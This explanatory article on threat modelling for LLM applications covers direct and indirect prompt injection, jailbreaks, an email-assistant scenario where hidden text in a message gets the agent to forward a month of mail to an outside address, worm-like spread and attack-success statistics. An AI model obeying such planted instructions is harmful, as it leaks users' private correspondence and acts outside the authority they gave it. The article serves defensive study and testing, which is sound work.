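# Threat modelling for applications built on language models, and why manual testing misses adversarial failures

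## What an LLM application consists of and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is software that sends text to the model and uses the reply, such as a shopping site's chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool that summarises contracts. The developer usually rents the model from a company like Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, writes instructions for it in plain English, and connects it to the data and functions the product needs. Developers commonly then try some inputs by hand and ship the product when the answers look right. In threat modelling, which software security has used for decades, a team instead starts by working out what could go wrong with the system, including what somebody might do to it on purpose, and decides what to do about each problem.

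The model is only one of the parts of an LLM application that can fail. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences in *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review. They define an LLM system as a set of software components that includes the model and may include a user interface, databases, connections to other services, and modules that process inputs and outputs. They say a security assessment should cover the weaknesses of all of these.

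### One request through an inbox assistant

An email assistant can read a user's inbox, summarise it and send mail in the user's name. The user asks it to summarise the morning's email and to confirm Thursday's meeting with whoever proposed it.

1. The software puts the system prompt at the top of the model's input. This is the developer's standing text, written long before the request. It sets out the assistant's job and its limits, and a description of two tools comes with it: one fetches emails and the other sends them.
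2. The software adds the user's request underneath.
3. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a function and the values to run it with. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. The surrounding software picks up the tool call and fetches the emails.
4. The software pastes the emails into the model's input, below everything already there, and runs the model again.
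5. The model produces a second tool call, this time to send the confirmation. The software sends the message and adds a line to the input recording that it went out.
6. The model writes the summary, and the software shows it to the user.

An application is an agent if its model chooses actions and carries them out over several steps, so even this simple assistant is an agent.

By step 6, the input contains text from the developer, the user, and everyone who emailed the user that morning, which anyone with the address can do. In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The assistant has one at step 4, where strangers' text comes in, and another at step 5, where the model's text becomes a real email.

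### Instructions and data in the same input

All of that text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how current models divide this sequence with role tags, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. The tags also determine priority. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat tool output (here, the fetched emails) as information rather than instructions.

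According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), model makers trained early models to follow instructions but not to choose between conflicting ones, which made attacks fairly easy. Model makers now train for an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model should follow the developer over the user, and the user over a tool output, when they conflict.

Models are trained to follow this ranking, but nothing in their architecture enforces it. To test whether a model internally distinguishes text by its tags, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation with the tags removed or changed. The results depended much more on how the text sounded than on how it was labelled. The most detailed part of this work concerns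 one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, so it is weaker evidence about the best commercial models of late 2026.

A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, because it can ignore a planted command for two different reasons. The model may treat the command as part of an email, with no authority, which would protect the user however the command was worded. Or the command may resemble attacks in the training data, which protects only against similar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on this resemblance.

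Developers often add their own protections, such as a delimiter around each email or a line in the system prompt warning that emails are not instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. The user's commands and the untrusted documents are still natural language in the same input, so these protections work only if the model treats the two differently.

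Older software had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Many applications store their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written web application takes whatever a visitor types into, say, a surname field and pastes it into the middle of an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database executes it, which can let an outsider read or alter the whole database through that one field.

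Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The developer sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the value, such as a surname, separately. The database engine then never interprets that value as a command, whatever characters it contains.

The comparison with language models fails at this point, as David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it has no separate channel for the emails. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate into using them on their behalf. The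 inbox assistant fits this description because it has permission to send mail as the user, and a stranger without that permission may be able to get it to do so through the text of an email.

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a guide to threats against LLM applications, calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". David C is more careful and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix it as completely as SQL injection. Researchers are working on stronger separation between instructions and data, for instance with typed regions of the input or outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. Because of how models work, this separation is not guaranteed, but that doesn't mean it fails often. Measured failure rates vary enormously with the model and the attacker. Still, a programmer can confirm that a query is parameterised by reading the code, but can only estimate a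 model's resistance to planted instructions by attacking it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Direct prompt injection is text that a user types to make the model depart from the developer's instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes it as a change of task, in which the system prompt gives the model one task and the attacker writes a message that gets it to do another. The result may be goal hijacking, where the application does a job the developer never intended, such as the inbox assistant writing school essays, or prompt leakage, where it discloses text the developer meant to keep private, such as its system prompt.

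In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read while serving someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attack succeeds when the outside source influences the agent's behaviour despite having no authority to direct it.

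Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, describes an attack that could also happen to the inbox assistant. An attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent processes this email along with the rest and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The user made an ordinary request and may never find out that the messages were sent.

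A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as working malware. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Moia and colleagues found the two terms used interchangeably in the research literature. The programmer Simon Willison, who says he chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, objected to this in a March 2024 post (Willison, 2024). On his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if the application joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. Usage still varies, and some attacks fit both descriptions.

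The distinction matters to anyone relying on a model's published safety results, because a model with an excellent record against jailbreaks could still forward an email on an attacker's instructions. A model can learn to refuse a request for malware based on its content, since malware is objectionable whoever asks for it. But the inbox assistant is supposed to forward emails, so only the source of the instruction makes forwarding one wrong.

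### Who attacks, and what they gain

The least dangerous attacker is a curious user with an ordinary account. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to reveal its instructions with a single prompt. Often the attacker gets only the wording of a system prompt, which may embarrass the company or help a competitor. The prompt is more valuable to an attacker if the developer has put a password or confidential business rule in it, and the title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* suggests that doing so is unwise.

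A fraudster wants money or a favourable decision, and may or may not have an account. Shostack imagines an employee who adds a sentimental story to an expense claim to persuade a model to approve claims outside company policy. If the model decides and there are no other controls, the company pays for a stay at the Ritz. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's software will score.

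Criminals have begun to try this on email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that another company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for around $88,000, posed as messages from the target company's founders or chief executive, and went mostly to financial controllers. They used ordinary invoice fraud against human readers, but also contained instructions, invisible on screen, for any agent that summarised or acted on the mail.

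An outsider who never logs in can also attack the mailbox itself. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues listed what such an attacker could gain, and most of it applies directly to the inbox assistant. The attacker might steal credentials or private correspondence, have the assistant summarise somebody else's email falsely, or make the assistant useless to its owner. Because the assistant both receives and sends mail, a planted instruction could also make it send the same instruction to the user's contacts, spreading like a computer worm. If the application keeps a memory between sessions, an instruction copied into that memory could outlast the conversation in which it arrived.

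The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that acts on it. The agent's access limits the damage. According to David C, the worst case for an agent with tools is whatever the attacker could do if handed those tools. For the inbox assistant, that means a stranger could read the user's mail and write to people as the user.

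### Success rates and the two meanings of "threat model"

Researchers report the success of these attacks in two ways, which can give very different numbers for the same test. Anthropic defines the attempt-level success rate as the fraction of all attack attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level success rate as the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is a particular test situation, such as one inbox, one user request and one goal for the attacker.

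Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level success rate is 1%. The scenario-level rate, which is the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all ten successes fell in the same scenario and 100% if every scenario had one. The two rates also differed widely in a coding test that Anthropic ran without its injection-specific safeguards, where 9.26% of attempts succeeded but 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

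The rate a developer should care about depends on the attacker. An attacker who can keep trying against one valuable target needs only one success, so the scenario-level rate is closer to the real risk. For a fraudster who sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes, the attempt-level rate is the better guide, and a rate of 1% would mean about ten compromised mailboxes. A scenario-level rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because extra attempts can raise it but never lower it.

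A test has to assume several things about the attacker, including how many attempts they get. Research papers call these attacker assumptions the "threat model". When Anthropic describes its coding and computer-use tests as having a "deliberately permissive threat model", it means that the attacker can tune attacks on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many tries at each, advantages that real attackers typically lack.

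Engineers use "threat model" more broadly, to mean the product of analysing their own system. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A representation can be as simple as a diagram of the inbox assistant with its tools and trust boundaries marked. The analysis draws on assumptions about the attacker, the value of what the system holds, and the harm each tool could do. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well.

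## What developers do when they test a system prompt by hand

Suppose the developer of the inbox assistant has written a first system prompt, a few sentences telling the model to summarise the morning's email and answer simple messages. She tries it on her own inbox. The summary is twice as long as she wanted, so she adds a line asking for at most five bullet points. The next summary is short but leaves out a message from her manager, so she adds a line about which senders matter. After a few more rounds, the summaries look right. Before she ships the assistant, she may also email herself one crude planted instruction, see the assistant ignore it, and decide that she has dealt with prompt injection.

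This is manual testing, in which a developer informally tries inputs by hand. It differs from red teaming, where people or programs test a system in an organised way by trying to make it fail as an attacker would. Real developers describe much the same loop. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people who build software around prompts. Eleven of them started with a basic description of the task and revised it as they watched the model's replies. Any revision could produce new unwanted behaviour, which sent them back to the prompt. One developer called the process "unscientific", and the researchers called it "rapid and unsystematic".

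### The "Why Johnny Can't Prompt" study

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. For an earlier study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to improve a chatbot by editing its prompt, and watched them work. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and was meant to guide a home cook through a recipe.

The participants used BotDesigner, a no-code tool that the researchers had built for the study. They could edit the chatbot's instructions, chat with it as a cook would, and mark replies that had gone wrong. They could also run a revised prompt against earlier conversations to see which replies changed. This made it fairly easy to check whether fixing one problem had caused another.

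The participants mostly chatted until something looked wrong, edited the prompt, and chatted again. They overgeneralised from single replies, sometimes concluding from one good reply that a problem was fixed, or from one bad reply that an approach would never work. They also tended to assume, from their experience of instructing other people, that an instruction a person would understand was enough for the model.

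The ten participants were not AI experts, and they were not testing security. Nobody attacked the recipe chatbot, and it had nothing worth stealing. The sample was small, and GPT-3 was much worse at following instructions than the models of late 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how often prompts fail today. It is useful here because it records how people decide that a prompt works. It does not show whether professionals do better.

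### What professional developers report

Thirteen of the 20 developers that Liang and colleagues interviewed judged replies by reading them. One, who had built a tool that summarises voice memos, tested it by talking to his phone for about ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense. Nine of the 20 also ran scripted tests over larger sets of examples. One developer described trying three or four examples by hand at first, then running 50 to 100 cases once a proper test was in place.

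Even developers who had written dozens of prompts struggled to predict what a model would do with a new one. They often fixed faults by trying random changes until something worked, because a prompt has no equivalent of the faulty line of code that a programmer can usually find.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found a similar mixture in interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials that they judged by feel, and only three of them could explain with any clarity what they did. Seventeen practitioners described collecting feedback from users, 15 consulted subject experts, and 13 tried some kind of automated test. Eleven were trying to make their methods repeatable, and most of those said they hadn't yet succeeded.

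The largest of these studies, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), surveyed practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 31 survey respondents with deployed agents who answered the question, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected answers).

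The 74% includes teams in which a specialist approves each action before it happens, which is much more careful than a developer glancing at five summaries, so it is not the share of teams that release on intuition alone. The survey also drew heavily on the researchers' own professional networks.

### Whether developers test for prompt injection

There is little direct evidence on how developers view prompt injection. The studies above were about building and evaluating products in general, and security came up only in passing.

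The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. They said they got security implicitly from the system's design, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. This is reasonable, since an inbox assistant with no tool for sending mail can't forward anything, even if a stranger's email tells it to. But the same survey found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, and that 52% mainly serve a company's own employees. Restricting an agent to employees stops strangers from messaging it directly, but doesn't keep their text out of the documents and emails it reads.

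Five of the 20 developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues had asked coworkers to stress-test or red-team a prompt. The researchers don't report how thorough these sessions were, or how many looked for attacks rather than ordinary failures.

Researchers can check what people say in interviews against code repositories. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity). The study recorded which kinds of test each project contained, and a project could have several.

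| Kind of test in the repository | Projects | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests aimed at security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, adversarial, jailbreak or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Many of the 95 projects test the ordinary code around the model. For example, one browser agent has tests that confirm it blocks forbidden websites and removes password fields from the pages it reads. These tests are valuable because the block works regardless of the model's output. They don't show whether a hostile web page can steer the model into misusing the sites it is allowed to visit.

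Even the figure of eight may be a little high. One of the projects that Dai and colleagues give as an example checks that the software assembles its prompt in the right order and rejects malformed file paths. These checks are sensible, but they test the program that builds the prompt. The program could pass all of them and the model could still obey a planted instruction.

However, a repository shows only the tests that somebody saved. These counts leave out developers who attacked an agent by hand and companies that keep their security tests private. So 5.1% is the share of popular open-source projects with visible, repeatable tests of this kind, and the share of developers who have ever tried an attack is surely higher.

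Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 edition of a well-known list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers. As the headline suggests, recorded incidents remain fairly few, which may be part of why a developer with a deadline spends the time on something else.

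Another possible reason is that the work has become too specialised. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that typical developers no longer have the expertise to deal with all the ways an agent can be attacked. It calls for ready-made protections that developers can add without being experts in prompt injection, such as hardened sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can access). The repository counts are consistent with this unmeasured opinion, but they would look the same if developers understood the risk and gave it low priority, or if they were deliberately relying on controls outside the model.

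### Where the loop goes wrong

Five habits in this loop could let an attack through. Researchers have observed some of them, and developers have described others. None of these studies tested the same application by hand and then under attack, so each habit's effect on security is an inference.

The person who wrote the prompt also chooses the test inputs. She knows what the assistant is for, so she asks for the kind of thing it does. Developers complain that this hides ordinary faults. One told Liang and colleagues that a prompt could seem really good and then turn out "just terrible" on a completely different set of inputs. The same developer and two others had products that worked less well for culturally diverse users after launch. These are individual reports, and nobody has measured how much a narrow choice of inputs conceals. I infer that the same habit also conceals attacks. I think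 that inference is safe when the developer tests on her own inbox, because probably no email there comes from someone trying to take over the assistant, and any attack she plants will be one she was able to think of.

Developers also tend to choose tests that confirm the behaviour they want. A hundred good summaries are decent evidence that the assistant summarises well, but almost none about whether it would forward the inbox to a stranger, because none of the inputs contained an instruction to do so. The evidence for this habit is mostly indirect. The repository counts are consistent with it, but they cover saved tests, not what developers type by hand. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues did use red teamers, but described their job as finding cases where the system "is simply not capable of giving a reasonable answer", which overlaps only partly with looking for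 harmful actions.

There is better evidence that people generalise from a single reply, because Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed them doing it. Applications usually run a model with some randomness in its choice of words, so the same input can get a good reply now and a bad one later. In conventional software, running the same function twice on the same value normally gives the same result, so one run is enough. A developer who expects the same of a model will treat a single refusal as a property of the system. But a failure that occurs once in a hundred tries will usually not appear in three or four.

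The best-documented habit is checking a fix only against the input that prompted it. *Botender*, a 2025 paper about a tool for designing chatbots in groups, summarises earlier research in which people without AI expertise refined a prompt for one scenario they had in mind, without considering the effect on other scenarios. Professionals run into the consequences too. Eight of the 20 developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues had seen a prompt get worse during development, often after adding new requirements, and one said that older instructions would suddenly "deactivate". Three said that a fix had introduced new errors.

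The same thing could happen to a protective instruction. Suppose the developer's planted email succeeds and the assistant forwards a message. She adds a line forbidding it to forward mail on the instructions of an email, sends the same email again, and sees the assistant refuse. She now knows that the new prompt stopped that email once, but not whether it would stop a differently worded one. A month later she tells the assistant to act on requests from her manager, which may weaken the earlier line for any email that claims to come from the manager. She won't find out unless she repeats the old test and some variants of it. No study in this group followed a protective instruction through later edits, so this example is only a plausible extension of what developers report about ordinary instructions.

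Finally, people expect a model to obey a prohibition as a person would. An employee who is told once that the accounts are confidential will usually understand why, and will be suspicious of a caller with an odd story. Participants in the recipe study brought expectations like this from human conversation. A professional developer told Liang and colleagues about a prompt containing "a very light threat" meant to stop the model from revealing its instructions. The threat was that sharing them would get everyone into trouble and do great harm to somebody's career. The researchers list this among the details that developers add to improve performance, but they did not test whether it kept the instructions secret.

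Current models make this mistake easier because they follow system prompts well. The developer forbids something, asks for it directly, and gets a polite refusal every time. But the prohibition holds only as long as the model gives it priority over the attacker's text. Researchers have observed that developers expect such prohibitions to hold, but it is unknown how often this expectation leads someone to ship an application with no protection beyond a sentence in the prompt.

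### What manual testing does well

Manual testing is still useful. Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to how language models behave, and reject the view that they are a stopgap until better metrics exist. One of their interviewees called the checks "irreplaceable". I think Van der Maden and colleagues are right when the aim is to judge a product's quality, which is mostly what their interviewees were trying to do.

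Many qualities that matter in a product have no standard score. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the results and asked whether each character sounded like a real person. She recorded marks out of ten in a huge spreadsheet, but every mark was a judgement of taste. Standard benchmarks would not have helped her, and another practitioner described them as "bordering on useless" for his own product. In medical transcription, one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a report. Someone who knows the clinic may spot it at once, but it would hardly change a general fluency score.

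Watching real users can show developers where their judgment of an output differs from the user's. A researcher on voice interfaces for cars described sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted. Only someone who knows what the product is for can decide whether such behavior needs fixing.

Manual testing is also a good way to find instructions that the model has misread. Seven of the developers Liang and colleagues interviewed traced wrong behaviour to a requirement that was missing or conflicted with another. One estimated that he had known only 20% of what he wanted at the start and had learned the rest by observing. Developers would find it hard to write tests for requirements they haven't discovered yet.

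A developer testing by hand can ask a chatbot for its system prompt in a few seconds, whereas Pan and colleagues describe teams in specialised fields that spent months collecting and labelling data for a benchmark. Such a test can catch a leak like the one that a student got from Bing Chat with a single prompt. If the system prompt comes out, the developer has proved that it can leak and needs no statistics to justify fixing it. She learns much less if it stays hidden, because someone else may word the request better.

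Some practitioners use informal trials to decide what to test properly. One who worked on tools for law enforcement began by prompting manually to learn what to look for. He then generated a larger set of replies with different prompts, models and settings, and asked users to rate them. Another practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues used a safety engineering method called system-theoretic process analysis. His team started instead by listing the outcomes it did not want, then worked out the hazards that could lead to them and turned those into requirements with tests attached. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had not met.

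## Why many attempts succeed where a few fail

The developer of the inbox assistant emailed herself one planted instruction, and the assistant ignored it. The same email might have worked on another run, and an attacker can resend it or send a hundred variations. How much she can learn from her test depends on how often the attack works and how many tries the attacker gets.

### The chance of at least one success

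Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. Assume for now that *p* is the same every time and that no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The attacker needs only one success, which happens in every case except the one where everything fails:

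chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

While *n* × *p* is small, the risk is close to *n* × *p*, so doubling the number of tries nearly doubles the risk. As *n* × *p* grows, the risk levels off towards 100%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, provides a realistic value of *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It reports a test of indirect prompt injection against coding agents in 40 scenarios. The attacker was Shade, an automated red-teaming tool that the security company Gray Swan had tuned on the same scenarios using earlier models. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario, or 8,000 in all. With no added safeguards and with "thinking" on, meaning that the model reasons in writing before it acts, 0.56% of the attempts (about 45) succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

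If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.0056, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about an 89% chance (0.9944^20) of seeing them all fail. An attacker who makes 200 attempts against the same system has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance passes 50% at about 124 attempts. The tester's chance of a successful attack is probably even lower than these figures suggest, because 0.56% is a trained attacker's success rate, and attacks she makes up in an afternoon will usually have a lower *p*.

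### What a clean run of tests can rule out

A developer who has seen no failures doesn't know *p*, and would like to work backwards from her result. She can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean run became surprising. The usual convention, 95% confidence, treats a result as surprising if it would happen less than one time in twenty. For 20 clean tries, the boundary is the value of *p* that solves

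(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. No failures in 20 tries is therefore compatible with a true success rate of anything up to about 14%. For more than about 20 tries, dividing three by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 0.56% | Highest *p* compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence |
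| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56% | 95% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 45% |
| 20 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 43% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 67% | 1.5% |
| 534 | 95% | 0.56% |

The developer's single planted email, shown in the first row, rules out almost nothing. She would need more than 500 attempts without a failure to show with this method that her assistant does as well as Opus 5's average in the coding test, and that is too many to type by hand.

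The 14% bound is a ceiling, not an estimate of the true rate. After a clean run of 20, someone with other reasons to think the model is robust can reasonably believe that the rate is much lower. The bound also covers only the kind of attempt she made. Ordinary requests for a summary don't count towards *n*, and twenty crude attacks are weak evidence of how the model would handle a skilled one.

Large professional tests have the same limitation. In a test of agents that use a web browser, Anthropic made ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If every scenario were equally hard, this would put the attack success rate below about 0.23%. If the scenarios differ, the evidence for any one of them may be only its own ten failed attempts, which are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

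### Why an average rate misleads

The scenarios in the coding test clearly weren't equally vulnerable. If every scenario had shared the same 0.56% success rate per attempt, each would have had a 67% chance of at least one successful attack in 200 attempts, and attacks would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. Luck could easily have made that 24 or 30, but it is a very poor explanation for the actual count of 13. Those 13 scenarios accounted for all of the 45 or so successes, at three or four each.

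The same thing happens in Anthropic's other results from July. The table below compares the number of scenarios where at least one attack succeeded with the number expected if every attempt were equally likely to succeed. All five rows are for tests with thinking on and 200 attempts per scenario. The "probes" in the second row are a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface directly.

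| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios predicted to fall | Scenarios that fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The prediction is too high in every row because it applies the average success rate to every scenario. If an attack succeeds 1.12% of the time in one scenario and never in another, the average rate is 0.56%. After 200 attempts on each, the expected number of broken scenarios is about 0.9, all of it from the first. If both had a rate of 0.56%, the expected number would be about 1.35. Further successes in a scenario that is already broken raise the average rate but don't increase the number of broken scenarios. Putting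 the average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the expected number of broken scenarios, and any variation in rates between scenarios lowers that number.

An average success rate may not match the rate for any actual task. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came from one scenario. The rate there was about 7.5%, which would give an attacker a 79% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. The other 13 scenarios each withstood all 200 attempts. The average would therefore greatly understate the risk to a product that resembles the weak scenario and overstate it for one that resembles the rest, and developers can't tell from the average alone which case applies to them.

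A scenario that withstood every attempt may still be vulnerable. One with a true attack success rate of 0.3% would survive 200 attempts more often than not. Counts of broken scenarios are therefore noisy when successes are rare. For Claude Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's models, switching the probes on slightly lowered the share of successful coding attacks, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase doesn't show that the probes created new weaknesses.

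Differences in difficulty between tasks also change how risk grows with the number of attempts. With a single fixed *p*, each extra attempt shrinks the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor, so the attacker approaches certainty quickly. When tasks vary, the attacker succeeds at the easy ones early and spends most later attempts on the hard ones, so risk grows more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier jailbreak experiments that found this slower growth. When the experimenters averaged the success rate over many prompts, the negative logarithm of the average fell as a power law in the number of attempts, which means that each doubling of the attempts reduced it by the same proportion. The average success rate keeps rising, but each further gain takes more attempts.

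A benchmark that Gray Swan built with several partners, drawing on its work on public attack competitions, shows the effect over far fewer attempts. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15, where the formula predicts 38%. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.2% and 2.0%. The formula overestimates the 15-attempt rate for both models, but a reader who relied on the single-attempt rate would have underestimated the risk from 15 attempts by a factor of six or more.

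Attack success rose much more steeply with repeated attempts against earlier Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th (57.1% with safeguards), although none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a constrained coding environment.

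The newer figures need care too, because they depend on what counts as the system under test. Anthropic repeated the coding test in September 2026 and for the first time included fallbacks, in which a safety classifier blocks a request to the main model and an older model answers instead. The rate for Opus 5 rose to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose to 27 of 40. That number matches the earlier prediction only by coincidence, since nearly all 40 would break if every attempt had the same 2.68% chance of success. Opus 4.8, which is much easier to attack, answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response, and this probably explains most of the rise. A customer who sends requests to Opus 5 gets the combination, so the September figure is the better guide to a deployed product. Opus 5.5 followed later that month, and Anthropic says it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt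 injection test reported.

### One message sent to many people

So far, *n* has been the number of attempts one attacker makes against one target. It can also be the number of people who receive the same message.

If an email has a 0.56% chance of taking over any given inbox assistant, and 1,000 people with such an assistant receive it, the attacker can expect between five and six successes. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.6%. Each recipient sees only one attempt, as does a developer who tests the email once on her own inbox.

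The outcomes probably aren't independent, since every copy of the assistant runs the same model with the same system prompt. An email that works on one copy is likely to work on others. The average is still five or six, but extreme outcomes are more likely. Most emails of this kind might fail on every copy while an occasional one takes over hundreds of inboxes, which is worse for the company than a few takeovers at a time because the damage arrives all at once.

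A single email can also give an attacker more than one attempt against the same person. If it stays in the inbox and the assistant reads it again for the next day's summary, the attacker gets another attempt without sending anything else.

### When attempts do not add up this way

Real attempts can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, *p*. If a developer sets the model's randomness to zero, repeating an identical input will mostly produce the same reply, so a second try adds little. If an attacker learns from each refusal, *p* rises as the attempts go on. *p* also depends on both the model and the attacker. A stronger version of Shade later succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios.

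Scoring errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successful attacks do. Most large tests use a program to decide whether each attempt succeeded. If that program wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as successes, about 87% of safe scenarios would appear to have been broken at least once after 200 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a test that sent unchanged harmful requests to a model several times. The measured success rate was 100% with a check that looked only for the wording of a refusal, 50% when another language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand.

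Even the lowest of those figures means that a refusal on one run didn't rule out a harmful answer on a later one. The researchers hypothesize that the model may suppress such answers only some of the time, so that more sampling reveals them. Another possible explanation is that repeated sampling produces more incoherent text that gets past the grader. The researchers also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and they recommend publishing failure rates for several numbers of attempts. A developer reading someone else's results should look for those rates.

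The defender can also reduce *n*. At *p* = 0.56%, limiting each account to 20 attempts instead of 200 would cut an attacker's chance of at least one success from 67% to 11%. This helps only while accounts are hard to get, because an attacker with ten accounts can still make 200 attempts.

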